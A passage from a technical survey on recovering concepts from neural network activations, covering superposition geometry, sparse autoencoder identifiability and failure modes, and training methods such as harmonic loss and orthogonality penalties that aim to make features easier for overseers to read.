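Besides probing for single concepts, overseers would like to break an activation down into all the concepts it contains, without labels to go by. Suppose a model has m features, each with a unit direction $v_j$, and an input activates k of them with strengths $x_j$. The activation is then

$$h=\sum_{j=1}^m x_jv_j = Vx,$$

where the directions are the columns of V and all but k entries of x are zero. The overseer has to work back from h to x. If m is larger than d, infinitely many choices of x give the same h, so recovery is possible only if k is small.

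Neural collapse presents an easier problem, because each input belongs to exactly one class and a simplex fits at most d + 1 classes. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out that collapse and superposition have similar geometry but treat them as distinct phenomena.

### Shapes that come from sparsity

Regular shapes also appear in networks that never see a class label. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generated artificial inputs with m features, each of which was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress these inputs into d dimensions and rebuild them:

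$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

The loss was the squared error of the rebuilt features, weighted by their importance. When most features were active at once, the network gave each of the d most important ones its own dimension and did not represent the rest. When features were sparse, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed small regular shapes in perpendicular subspaces. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

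$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j\langle\hat W_i,W_j\rangle^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature i and $\hat W_i$ is the same vector rescaled to unit length. The table shows four of the shapes and how many features 30 dimensions could hold if every feature belonged to a shape of that kind.

| Shape | Dimensions | Features | Dimensions per feature | Features in 30 dimensions | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
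| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 40 | 0.33 |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 45 | 0.50 |
| Opposite pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 75 | 0.81 |

The first three shapes are simplices with four, three and two points. A single simplex filling all 30 dimensions would hold only 31 features.

Sparsity and labels lead to similar shapes because a very sparse input rarely has more than one active feature, just as a labelled image has only one class. Suppose only feature i is active and the constants b are zero. The output for another feature j is then wrong only if $\langle W_j,W_i\rangle$ is positive, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Right and obtuse angles therefore cause no error. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid acute angles, and d opposite pairs reach this limit. Alcala and colleagues found that the best classifiers with between d + 2 and 2d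 classes also avoid acute angles.

These shapes become ambiguous when two features are active together. If the two features point in opposite directions, an activation of 0.6 along the first could mean that the first has strength 0.6, or that the first has strength 1 and the second 0.4. This ambiguity adds little to the training loss if the features are rarely active together. If each is independently active on one input in 100, both are active on one in 10,000. But an overseer may care about that rare combination.

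Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are partly specific to their toy model. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the experiment with up to 160 features in 20 dimensions. At the most extreme setting, where each feature was zero 99 per cent of the time, every direction overlapped slightly with many others. Bal reports 0.08 dimensions per feature, but used a formula that omits the rescaling to unit length. The original formula would give about 0.11, close to the 0.125 expected if the features divided the space equally. Small polytopes may therefore be a poor guide to models with many more features than dimensions.

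### How many features a reader can separate

Recovering many concepts from one activation remains difficult even when the overseer knows every feature's direction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by representing colours in a plane, with red, green and blue at the corners of an equilateral triangle and red at (1, 0).

A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) gives the activation (1/3, 0). A salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) gives the same activation, because the three directions sum to zero and adding equal amounts of all three doesn't change the result. If at most two colours can be active, dark red is the only colour that gives this activation.

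The same reasoning works for any simplex. As long as strengths cannot be negative and at least one feature is inactive, the activation determines every strength. A simplex of d + 1 directions therefore lets us recover up to d active features at once. But it stores only one more feature than it has dimensions, so it does little to solve the problem of superposition.

For larger sets of directions, compressed sensing provides a classical guarantee based on coherence, which we write as ρ. Suppose two different sets of strengths, each with at most k active features, produce the same activation. Their difference z has at most 2k non-zero entries and satisfies Vz = 0. Let $z_i$ be its largest entry in absolute value. Taking the inner product of Vz with $v_i$ gives

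$$|z_i|=\Big|\sum_{j\ne i}\langle v_i,v_j\rangle z_j\Big|\le(2k-1)\,\rho\,|z_i|.$$

This is impossible if $(2k-1)\rho<1$, so the strengths are unique whenever

$$k<\frac12\left(1+\frac1\rho\right).$$

The triangle has a coherence of 1/2, so k must be below 1.5, which means the guarantee covers only one active feature. This limit is exact if strengths can be negative, because red at strength 1 gives the same activation as green and blue both at −1. The colour example allows two active features because it rules out negative strengths.

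The Welch bound limits how low the coherence $\rho$ can be. Its proof uses the table of inner products $V^\top V$, which has at most d non-zero eigenvalues. These sum to m, so their squares sum to at least $m^2/d$. The table's squared entries have the same sum, which is at most $m+m(m-1)\rho^2$. Combining the two inequalities gives $\rho\ge\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$. When m is much larger than d, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt d$, and adding more directions hardly raises it.

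An equiangular tight frame of 276 directions in 23 dimensions reaches this bound. Its coherence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{276-23}{23\times275}}=0.2,$$

and 276 is the largest number of equiangular directions that a 23-dimensional space could hold. The guarantee requires k to be below 3, so even this very symmetric arrangement ensures recovery of only two active features.

### Typical and worst cases

That guarantee covers the worst possible combination of features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show how much this matters for a simple reader that takes the inner product of the activation with every direction, adds a constant and applies ReLU. A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes its coefficients the same way. All active features have strength 1, and the reader succeeds if exactly the right features get positive values. In the table, "order" means up to a constant factor.

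| Directions | Which features are active | Active features the reader can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Low coherence, evenly covering the space | Random | Order $d/\log m$ |
| Equiangular tight frame, m > d + 1 | Any combination | Order $\sqrt d$ |
| Random (Gaussian) | Any combination | At least order $\sqrt{d/\log m}$ |

In the worst case, all the overlaps add up. If each is about $1/\sqrt d$, then around $\sqrt d$ of them are enough to make an inactive feature look fully active. With a random combination, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, and their sum is typically only about $\sqrt{k/d}$ in size. The theorem for random combinations requires coherence well below $1/\log m$ and directions that cover the space evenly, but it doesn't require equal angles.

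For equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the exact worst-case limit on the number of active features. It equals 1/ρ rounded up to a whole number, then halved and rounded down. A frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions has a coherence of 1/7, so its limit is three. Yet they show an example with six active features in which a single threshold still picks out the right six.

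A rough calculation for a language model might assume a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, a strength of 1 for every active feature, and a threshold of 0.5. With 30 active features, the reader would almost never report a feature that isn't there. With 50 it would report about three such false features, with 100 about 700, and with 200 about 12,000. These figures are nearly the same for random directions as for directions with equal overlaps, because the average squared overlap is about 1/d in both cases.

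Equal angles help in the worst case. In this example, coherence at the Welch bound would guarantee recovery of 32 active features, close to the number at which random combinations start to cause errors. The guarantee for random directions is lower by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log m}$, or about four for a million features. But exactly equal angles are usually impossible. Unless m is d + 1 or 2d, a real equiangular tight frame can exist only if 1/ρ is an odd whole number, and here it is about 64.1.

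A better reader can also make up for less regular directions. Levine describes a theorem based on the restricted isometry property, which requires that

$$(1-\delta)\|x\|^2\le\|Vx\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|x\|^2$$

for every x with at most 2k non-zero entries. If δ is below $1/\sqrt2$, choosing the x with the smallest sum of absolute strengths among those that satisfy Vx = h recovers any k active features exactly. Random directions meet this condition with high probability once d is of order $k\log(m/k)$. This covers even the worst combinations, and for large d it allows far more active features than the $\sqrt d$ of the simple reader.

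Recovery therefore depends mostly on low coherence, and perfect symmetry adds little. This is encouraging for overseers, since language models show no sign of the equal angles that full collapse would produce. It also weakens the case for seeking an exact simplex or equiangular frame if ordinary low-overlap directions are enough.

### When the directions are unknown

In a real model the feature directions are unknown, so dictionary learning tries to infer them, along with the feature strengths, from a large collection of activations. An SAE is a fast way to do this, and researchers often call its learned directions atoms. No method can recover the order of the features or the scale of each direction, but those ambiguities are harmless.

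If activations are exact sums of k features, sparsity can in principle determine everything else. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem guaranteeing that a suitable collection of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples fixes the dictionary, provided different sets of k active features always produce different activations. For 4,096 features with 40 active at once, that is more than $10^{194}$ examples. Far fewer may suffice, but the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary training set is enough.

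In an SAE, a sparsity penalty on the sum of the strengths also makes them systematically too small. Bal demonstrated this by keeping the same active atoms and refitting only their strengths, which rose by 22.5 per cent on average. A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and its strengths showed no such bias.

Features that occur together cause a deeper problem. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and are always active together, with strengths that vary independently between 0.5 and 1. Every activation then lies between the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). An SAE can rebuild every activation from these two blended directions, rescaled to unit length, using coefficients with a smaller sum. When both features have strength 1, the true directions need coefficients that sum to 2, while the blended ones need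 only 1.49. The penalty therefore makes the SAE favour two atoms that each mix both concepts, even though the true directions are perpendicular. If the strengths were always equal, a single merged atom would be enough.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a condition that any locally optimal dictionary must satisfy. Let θ be the angle between two atoms, $z_2$ the strength of the second atom on a given example, and $\bar z_2$ its average over all examples. If the second atom is sometimes inactive, then −cos θ has to lie within the range that

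$$\frac{z_2-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

covers while the first atom is inactive. This value is −1 when the second atom is inactive, and it can be large when a rare atom is active. If examples without the first atom include both cases, with the second atom at twice its average strength or more, the range contains every possible value of −cos θ and the pair passes at any angle. Strongly correlated features can therefore pass too, as long as each sometimes appears without the other.

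The condition fails when one feature never appears without another. Every labrador is a dog, so whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, and the only value in the range is −1. The condition then requires the two atoms to point in exactly the same direction. Dorrell uses this to explain two known behaviors of SAEs. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature such as "dog" with features for separate breeds. In feature absorption, an atom for "starts with S" stays inactive on the word "short" because that word has its own atom.

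An inspector could easily misinterpret either tendency. If an SAE has no general "dog" atom, that is not evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the SAE's objective rules out such hierarchies whether or not the model has it. A larger dictionary doesn't solve this, since Dorrell shows that with enough atoms, an optimal dictionary can assign a separate atom to every example.

Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of text used to train it. But violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One atom responded to islands and beaches in ordinary text but to indentation in code. A monitor built on such an atom could end up detecting something different when the model starts a different kind of task.

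Sometimes the model itself merges concepts. In one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, six features formed three pairs whose members were always active together. When features were sparse, the network arranged them in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As they became less sparse, each pair collapsed into one direction that represented only the sum of the two features' strengths. An SAE that found this merged direction would accurately reflect the network, even though the two concepts are separate in the world.

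No one has worked out in general when merging happens, and Levine poses this as open problem MAIS-03. In this problem, activations have the form $h=Vx+\xi$, where ξ is noise and some features tend to occur together, and the estimator minimises reconstruction error plus the usual sparsity penalty. The problem is to find when every minimiser recovers the true directions and when it merges some of them. The answer should depend on coherence, sparsity, the number of examples and the correlations between features. Neural collapse suggests a way to improve only coherence, and the two perpendicular features show that low coherence alone is not enough.

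### Agreement between training runs

Since nobody knows a real model's true features, researchers often check whether SAEs trained from different random starts find the same ones. Earlier work that Song and colleagues cite found an overlap as low as 30 per cent for standard SAEs. Song and colleagues trained several types of SAE on the language model Pythia-160M and paired the atoms from two runs to maximise the average absolute cosine similarity. For TopK SAEs, this average was about 0.80.

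Rare atoms were the least stable. Those active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners in the other run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active group. Less similar pairs also seemed to differ more in meaning. When a language model compared automatically written descriptions of paired atoms on a scale from 1 to 10, the most similar pairs scored 8.3 and the least similar 1.7.

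Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that two runs must nearly agree under certain conditions. Their theorem uses a weaker form of restricted isometry, in which the inequality must hold for the atoms active on one input combined with those active on another, rather than for every possible combination of atoms. They also assume that both SAEs reconstruct the activations accurately, that the strengths vary enough, and that no two atoms always occur together. Under these conditions, the two dictionaries and their coefficients match up to order and sign, with an error that goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

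These assumptions also limit coherence. Each atom is active on some input, so every pair of atoms appears in the combined set for some two inputs. For a pair with cosine c, the isometry condition requires |c| to be at most δ. A dictionary with two nearly opposite atoms therefore fails the condition unless δ is close to 1. Nelson and colleagues avoid such pairs by allowing negative coefficients, so one atom can represent both directions.

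They compared four versions of the SAE on Pythia-160M and on artificial activations generated from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. In the table, "directions" is the average absolute cosine between paired atoms from two runs. "Active atoms" is the share of atoms active in at least one run that are active in both.

| SAE | Artificial, directions | Artificial, active atoms | Pythia, directions | Pythia, active atoms |
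|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder also added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full method worked almost perfectly on artificial data, but on Pythia it was slightly less stable than an ordinary TopK SAE. Allowing negative coefficients helped in both settings. The isometry penalty made Pythia's dictionary better conditioned. A slower algorithm that chooses atoms one at a time then gave more consistent results between runs, but the SAE's own encoder gave less consistent ones. Reconstruction errors on Pythia were 0.15 to 0.18 for activations of unit length, far from the accurate reconstruction the theorem requires.

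Even if two runs agree perfectly, they might not have recovered the model's features faithfully. The assumption that no two atoms always occur together applies to the atoms the SAE has learned, not to the features the model uses. If two features always occur together and both runs merge them in the same way, the runs can satisfy the theorem's assumptions and still agree on the wrong answer. Nelson and colleagues describe stability as a minimum requirement.

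### Recovered directions that never activate

Bal tested a more direct requirement, that an atom should respond when its feature is present. He used a toy network that compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of the features. He trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the network's activations, then matched each of the 22 features to the atom with the largest absolute cosine. He counted a feature as recovered if this cosine was at least 0.90. He then presented each feature on its own and checked whether the matched atom became active and whether removing or adding it changed the network's output.

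An SAE that used four atoms at a time recovered all 22 features by the cosine test, but two of the matched atoms never activated for their features. An SAE that used 13 at a time recovered 18 features, and three of its matched atoms never activated for theirs. These five atoms had cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998 with their features, so an atom can match a feature's direction almost perfectly and still never activate for it.

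The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for the poorer SAE, 77 per cent. This is 17 of all 22 matched pairs in an earlier run, most of which did not reach the 0.90 threshold. With the same settings, the earlier runs recovered only about 11 per cent of the features, compared with 18 of 22 in the later run. Bal attributes the change to small differences in how the software performed the calculations. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but the inactive matches clearly exist.

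Opposite pairs explain all five cases. In the toy network, the directions of features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and both features matched the same atom. Because the atom could only have positive coefficients, it was active whenever feature 1 appeared and never for feature 8. A monitor that relied on it would miss feature 8 completely. Yet the atom's direction was very effective for steering. Subtracting it raised the network's output for feature 8 by 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

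The cosine test failed here partly because it ignored signs, which would have shown that the atom pointed away from feature 8. Bal also tested only the closest atom for each feature, and the SAE must use other atoms to rebuild the activation when feature 8 appears alone. The result shows that matching by absolute cosine can pick an atom that never responds to the feature, but it doesn't prove that the SAE had no atom for feature 8.

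An inspector who finds two opposite atoms can't tell from their signs alone whether they represent two separate concepts, as in the toy network, or the two halves of one variable. Dorrell proved that when activations vary along a single line, an optimal SAE with positive coefficients uses two opposite atoms if the variable is active more than half the time and the sparsity penalty is small.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. He estimated each concept's direction from eight prompts that involved it and eight that didn't, and lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the atom matched to one of them never activated. One atom was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

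Errors in the estimated directions may explain much of this. With eight examples per group and GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a difference of means would have a cosine of only about 0.59 with the true direction, even if the groups were 10 standard deviations apart and the noise were equal in every direction. Many concepts could miss the threshold for that reason alone. One inactive atom out of seven is also too little data to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

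## Training models for recoverable geometry

Developers can influence a model's geometry through their choice of loss and architecture. Several groups have trained networks to arrange their classes or concepts in a chosen way, but few tested whether this made the networks easier to inspect.

### Building the simplex into the classifier

The surest way to make the final layer's weight vectors form a simplex is to fix them in that arrangement before training, so that only the earlier layers learn. This prevents minority collapse, in which the weight vectors of rare classes merge. But the earlier layers then have to move each class's activations towards a direction chosen in advance, which may be far from where those activations start.

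Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, let the simplex turn to meet the activations. At each training step, they find the simplex closest to the current class means and use it as the classifier. Let the columns of $\bar H$ be the centred class means, let M be a standard simplex, and scale both matrices to the same overall size. The problem is then

$$\min_{U^\top U=I}\ \|\bar H-UM\|^2+\frac{\delta}{2}\|U-U_{\text{prev}}\|^2.$$

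The matrix U rotates the simplex into the activation space without changing its shape. The second term keeps U close to its value at the previous step, because several choices of U fit equally well and the classifier could otherwise jump between them. The table gives median test accuracy over five runs of 200 epochs.

| Dataset and network | Learned weights | Fixed simplex | Nearest simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
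| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 90.3% | 72.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 51.3% | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG13 | 67.5% | 62.8% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.0% | 61.5% | 65.4% |

The nearest-simplex method mainly speeds up training. On ImageNet it reached 63.4 per cent accuracy after 50 epochs, compared with 52.6 per cent for the network with learned weights. Accuracy with the fixed simplex was erratic, ranging from 57 to 91 per cent over five runs of VGG13 on CIFAR-10. The nearest-simplex method can also send gradients through the inner minimisation, but for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 this raised memory use from 2.7 to 18.9 gigabytes. Markou and colleagues left that step out on ImageNet.

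They measured accuracy, speed and the degree of collapse, but not whether anyone could read a concept from the activations. Reaching the simplex faster may just erase unlabelled distinctions sooner.

### Replacing inner products with distances

Under cross-entropy, a classifier can approach zero loss only by letting its scores grow without limit, so its weight vectors never settle. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, score classes by distance instead. If $r_c=\|h-w_c\|$ is the distance from an activation to the weight vector of class c, the network assigns that class the probability

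$$p_c=\frac{r_c^{-n}}{\sum_{c'} r_{c'}^{-n}},$$

and the harmonic loss is $-\log p_y$ for the right class y. The exponent n controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. Each weight vector becomes a centre that the examples of its class move towards, and the network always picks the nearest centre.

Suppose n is 2 and an activation lies 0.1 from its own class centre, 1 from a second and 3 from a third. The right class gets a probability of 98.9 per cent. If the activation reaches its own centre, that rises to 100 per cent wherever the other two centres are. The loss can therefore reach zero however the classes are spaced, provided each activation reaches its own centre, whereas cross-entropy with weight decay favours the equal spacing of a simplex. This could let a network keep related classes close together, although the differences between examples within a class would still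 disappear.

Small experiments are consistent with this. Baek and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers modulo 31, a task where the numbers naturally form a circle. With the harmonic loss, a simple network arranged its representations of the numbers in a nearly perfect circle in almost every run, but with cross-entropy it often did not. When a network trained with the harmonic loss had to complete parallelograms on a 5 × 5 grid, two dimensions held all the variance in its representations of the grid points. On MNIST, a single-layer classifier reached 92.49 per cent accuracy with the harmonic loss and 92.50 with cross-entropy, and the weights trained with the harmonic loss looked like pictures of the digits.

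The evidence from language models is weaker. Baek and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 models on web text, and the one with harmonic loss reached a validation loss of 3.146, against 3.159 for the other. They then took pairs of words with the same relation, such as "jump" and "jumped" with "fasten" and "fastened", and measured how far each set of four was from a parallelogram. The harmonic model did better on all 12 relations, but its learning rate was ten times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function. The measurement also covered only the two leading principal components of a 768-dimensional space, so it is weak evidence about whether an overseer could read a concept elsewhere in that space.

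In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) replaced the Euclidean distance in the harmonic loss with others, including cosine distance and the sum of absolute differences. Cosine distance gave the most consistent accuracy across image classifiers and also did well in GPT- and BERT-style language models. On Qwen-style models, they found no version that satisfactorily balanced performance, structure and energy use.

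They measured interpretability by how much variance the leading principal components explained, which is a poor guide to legibility. In a perfectly collapsed network with 100 balanced classes, the variance is split equally among 99 components, so the top two explain only about 2 per cent, while a network that placed every class along one line would score 100 per cent. For language models, they also counted a high effective rank as a sign of health, although it means that variance is spread across many components rather than concentrated in the leading ones.

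### Collapse and gender bias

In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately strengthened part of neural collapse in a language model, though to make it fairer rather than easier to inspect. They also compared BERT with three versions that other researchers had trained to reduce gender bias. They measured collapse on 425 gendered words, treating each word as a class. The table shows each measure before and after debiasing. Lower numbers mean more collapse in the first three columns, and higher numbers mean more in the last.

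| Method | Spread within classes (NC1) | Crowding of class means (NC2) | Unevenness of alignment (NC3) | Nearest-mean accuracy (NC4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mabel | 0.967 → 0.786 | 0.148 → 0.145 | 0.096 → 0.070 | 2.80 → 2.24 |
| ASE | 2.430 → 3.008 | 0.051 → 0.500 | 0.063 → 0.056 | 1.11 → 0.02 |
| BEC | 2.358 → 2.509 | 0.152 → 0.185 | 0.062 → 0.056 | 10.44 → 7.44 |

Only the third measure improved in all three models, and the fourth got worse in all three. The paper's title therefore overstates the finding. Xu and colleagues suggest that noisy text and different training methods make the other measures unstable.

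They then used the third measure as a penalty during fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NC3}}=\mathrm{std}_c\left(\cos\left(w_c,\ \mu_c-\mu_G\right)\right),$$

where the standard deviation is over the gendered words. Perfect self-duality makes every cosine 1 and the penalty zero. But the penalty is also zero if every cosine is 0.1, so it encourages equal alignment without requiring close alignment.

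Adding the penalty reduced bias on most of their tests. WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations equally well when the link goes against a stereotype. In the category where bias was worse, Mabel's gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 23.7 to 16.9 points, partly because its score on stereotypical sentences dropped from 84.9 to 81.1. General language performance changed little for most models, but Mabel lost 3.6 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Xu and colleagues did not test whether gender became easier to find in the activations.

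### Pushing learned features apart

Concept geometry offers a more direct approach. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalised overlap between the directions in an SAE, then made a language model work through it. They started with a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B that had 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions and used 20 of them at a time. They first trained it on mathematical word problems with the loss

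$$\frac{\|h-\hat h\|}{\|h\|}+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\langle v_i,v_j\rangle^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature i. They then froze the directions and inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, so that the later layers received only its reconstruction. Finally, they adapted the language model and the SAE's encoder to work together.

Their reason for reducing overlap is that it should make edits more precise. Suppose a reader estimates each feature's strength by projecting the activation onto its direction. Raising feature j by δ also changes the estimate for feature i by $\delta\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$. Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error in the model's output probabilities. If features are active at random with average strength zero, the limit is proportional to

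$$(m-1)\,\overline{\rho^2}\,(k\sigma^2+\delta^2),$$

where $\overline{\rho^2}$ is the average squared cosine between different directions, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an active feature's strength. This explains why lower overlap can help, but the limit is loose for an SAE of this size. Even the most even arrangement of its directions would leave the factor $(m-1)\overline{\rho^2}$ at about 27, because the calculation counts interference with every feature and the real SAE keeps only 20.

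They tested the edits on 12 features for men's first names. Whenever the feature for one name became active, they turned it off and inserted another. They tried every ordered pair of names on 30 word problems, for a total of 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of answers, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. In another test, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one that responded to aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem.

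The penalty had no significant effect on accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The model without a penalty also had an SAE inserted, so this comparison doesn't show how inserting the SAE itself affects accuracy.

Two other measures improved less clearly: the share of the original answer that remained, in the same order, in the edited one, and how much the pattern of active features changed.

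| Penalty strength λ | Original text kept | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Weak penalties made both measures worse, and only the strongest improved them. The task is also easy, because a person's name doesn't affect the right answer. It would be harder to change one fact that the solution depends on without disturbing the others.

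The orthogonality penalty made edits more precise, but it did not make the features easier to understand. A language model described what each feature responded to, then chose which of five text snippets best fitted the description. It chose correctly 37 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance, with no significant difference between penalties.

### What lower coherence costs

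Levine's open problem MAIS-04 is about the trade-off between coherence and task loss. One way to state it is to let L(ρ) be the lowest task loss a model can reach if no two of its feature directions have an absolute cosine above ρ. Lowering ρ can never lower L, and no arrangement of the directions can meet the limit if ρ is below the Welch bound. The problem is to find how steeply L rises as ρ falls toward that bound.

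Imposing low coherence on a classifier with six classes in three dimensions can roughly triple its loss. With all vectors at unit length and the logits divided by a temperature of 0.2, the best arrangement for classification has vectors pointing both ways along three perpendicular axes, and its lowest cross-entropy is 0.027. Placing the six vectors along an icosahedron's diagonals instead reduces the coherence from 1 to 0.45, but the cross-entropy rises to 0.079, even with the best choice of which way each vector points and the best activation for each class. This increase is worth accepting only if several features can be active together.

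Most training penalties don't control coherence, which is the largest overlap between any two directions, because they add up the squared overlaps over all pairs. Four directions in a plane, given by their angles, illustrate the difference.

| Angles | Average squared overlap | Coherence | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | 0.333 | 0.71 | 0.167 |
| 0°, 40°, 80°, 120° | 0.345 | 0.77 | 0.183 |
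| 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.333 |

Going from the second arrangement to the third lowers the average squared overlap but raises the coherence to 1. The concepts in each of two pairs now share a direction, so no reader can tell them apart. The first and third arrangements have the same average, so a squared penalty does not favor the first, even though it is better. Any two pairs of perpendicular directions have this average, whatever the angle between the pairs.

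Raising the overlaps to the fourth power ranks the three arrangements correctly, because large overlaps then count for much more. Higher powers come closer to penalising only the largest overlap, but training would depend on a few pairs at a time.

The difference matters more at the scale of a real SAE. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the sum of squared overlaps over all pairs can't fall below about 899,000, and random directions would already average within 4 per cent of the minimum. Two features with identical directions add only 1 to this sum. Miller and colleagues calculated the penalty on only 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step, so it included any given pair about once in 4,100 steps. A squared penalty can break up large clusters of similar features, but it does little to prevent a few pairs from overlapping heavily.

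If there are no more concepts than dimensions, an average overlap of zero means every overlap is zero, so the conflict disappears. But training may stop well before the average reaches zero.

### Separating named concepts

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, used 256 named concepts in 256 dimensions, which is enough dimensions for all the concept directions to be perpendicular. They froze a large image and text model, then trained one small network on its image embeddings and another on its text embeddings. They wanted concepts such as "red", "round" and "wooden" to have separate directions in the output that people could add together.

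Part of the overlap between concept directions comes from how people estimate them. Suppose "red" adds (1, 0) to an image's activation and "round" adds (0, 1). Half the objects pictured are red and half are round, but 80 per cent of the red objects are round, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The difference of means for "red" is then (1, 0.6), because red objects are also more often round. For "round" it is (0.6, 1). The two estimates have a cosine of 0.88, although the true effects are perpendicular.

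Zhou and Gerych avoid this by estimating all the effects together. If the rows of Y are the centred concept labels for n images and the rows of Z are their centred activations, the estimated effects are the rows of

$$B=\left(\frac{Y^\top Y}{n}+\alpha I\right)^{-1}\frac{Y^\top Z}{n}.$$

The inverse corrects for concepts that occur together, and α keeps the estimates stable for rare or closely related ones. After each pass through the data, one extra training step penalises the average squared cosine between the rows of B. The other steps keep each image close to its caption.

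They trained on 18,211 images of 1,298 kinds of object, with labels from another AI model. To test whether the directions could be combined by addition, they took ten attributes of an image from an unseen category and scored each of 278 candidate images by the sum of its coordinates along those ten directions. They then checked whether the right image ranked in the top five. The table also shows how well single coordinates detected their own concepts, measured as the probability of ranking an image with the concept above one without it.

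| Method | Typical overlap | Right image in top five | Single-concept detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, no penalty | 0.171 | 57.2% | 0.907 |
| Difference of means, with penalty | 0.124 | 62.0% | not reported |
| ConceptBasis | 0.057 | 72.8% | 0.868 |
| Trained directly on retrieval | 0.104 | 82.2% | 0.900 |

Compared with applying the penalty to differences of means, ConceptBasis halved the overlap and raised retrieval by almost 11 points. Performance at matching images to captions hardly changed. But single concepts were harder to detect than with plain differences of means, which can use sky as evidence for an aeroplane. ConceptBasis is designed to remove that kind of evidence, so an overseer who only needs to know when a concept is present may prefer the plain difference of means.

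Lower overlap alone does not explain good retrieval. Training directly on the retrieval task gave the best result despite nearly twice the overlap. Zhou and Gerych also took the network trained without a penalty and replaced its directions with the closest perpendicular set. This brought the overlap to zero, but retrieval reached only 65.7 per cent. The concepts have to be separate in the activations themselves, because choosing perpendicular directions after training can't separate them.

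The overlap figure is a root-mean-square average, so it doesn't show how much the worst pair overlaps. Random directions in 256 dimensions would have a typical overlap of 0.063, close to what ConceptBasis achieved. An average of 0.057 would be possible even if 106 pairs of concepts had identical directions and all other pairs were perpendicular. Nothing suggests this happened, but publishing the maximum overlap would rule it out. The experiment also doesn't test superposition, because it never has more concepts than dimensions.

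A stricter option is to anchor a concept to a fixed direction, so that an inspector knows in advance where to look. Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced an early version, concept whitening, in 2020. As Zhou and Gerych describe it, the method removes correlations between the coordinates of a layer in an image classifier and rotates the layer so that each axis lines up with examples of a named concept. Because the method averages over those examples, an axis for aeroplanes can still respond to sky.

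Uncorrelated axes also can't perfectly match concepts that are correlated with each other. "Red" and "round" in the example have a correlation of 0.6, so two uncorrelated axes can't both have a correlation above about 0.95 with their respective concepts. If the concepts had a correlation of 0.9, the limit would be about 0.85. The joint regression in ConceptBasis doesn't have this limit, because perpendicular effects don't require uncorrelated strengths.

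### Language models with concepts built in

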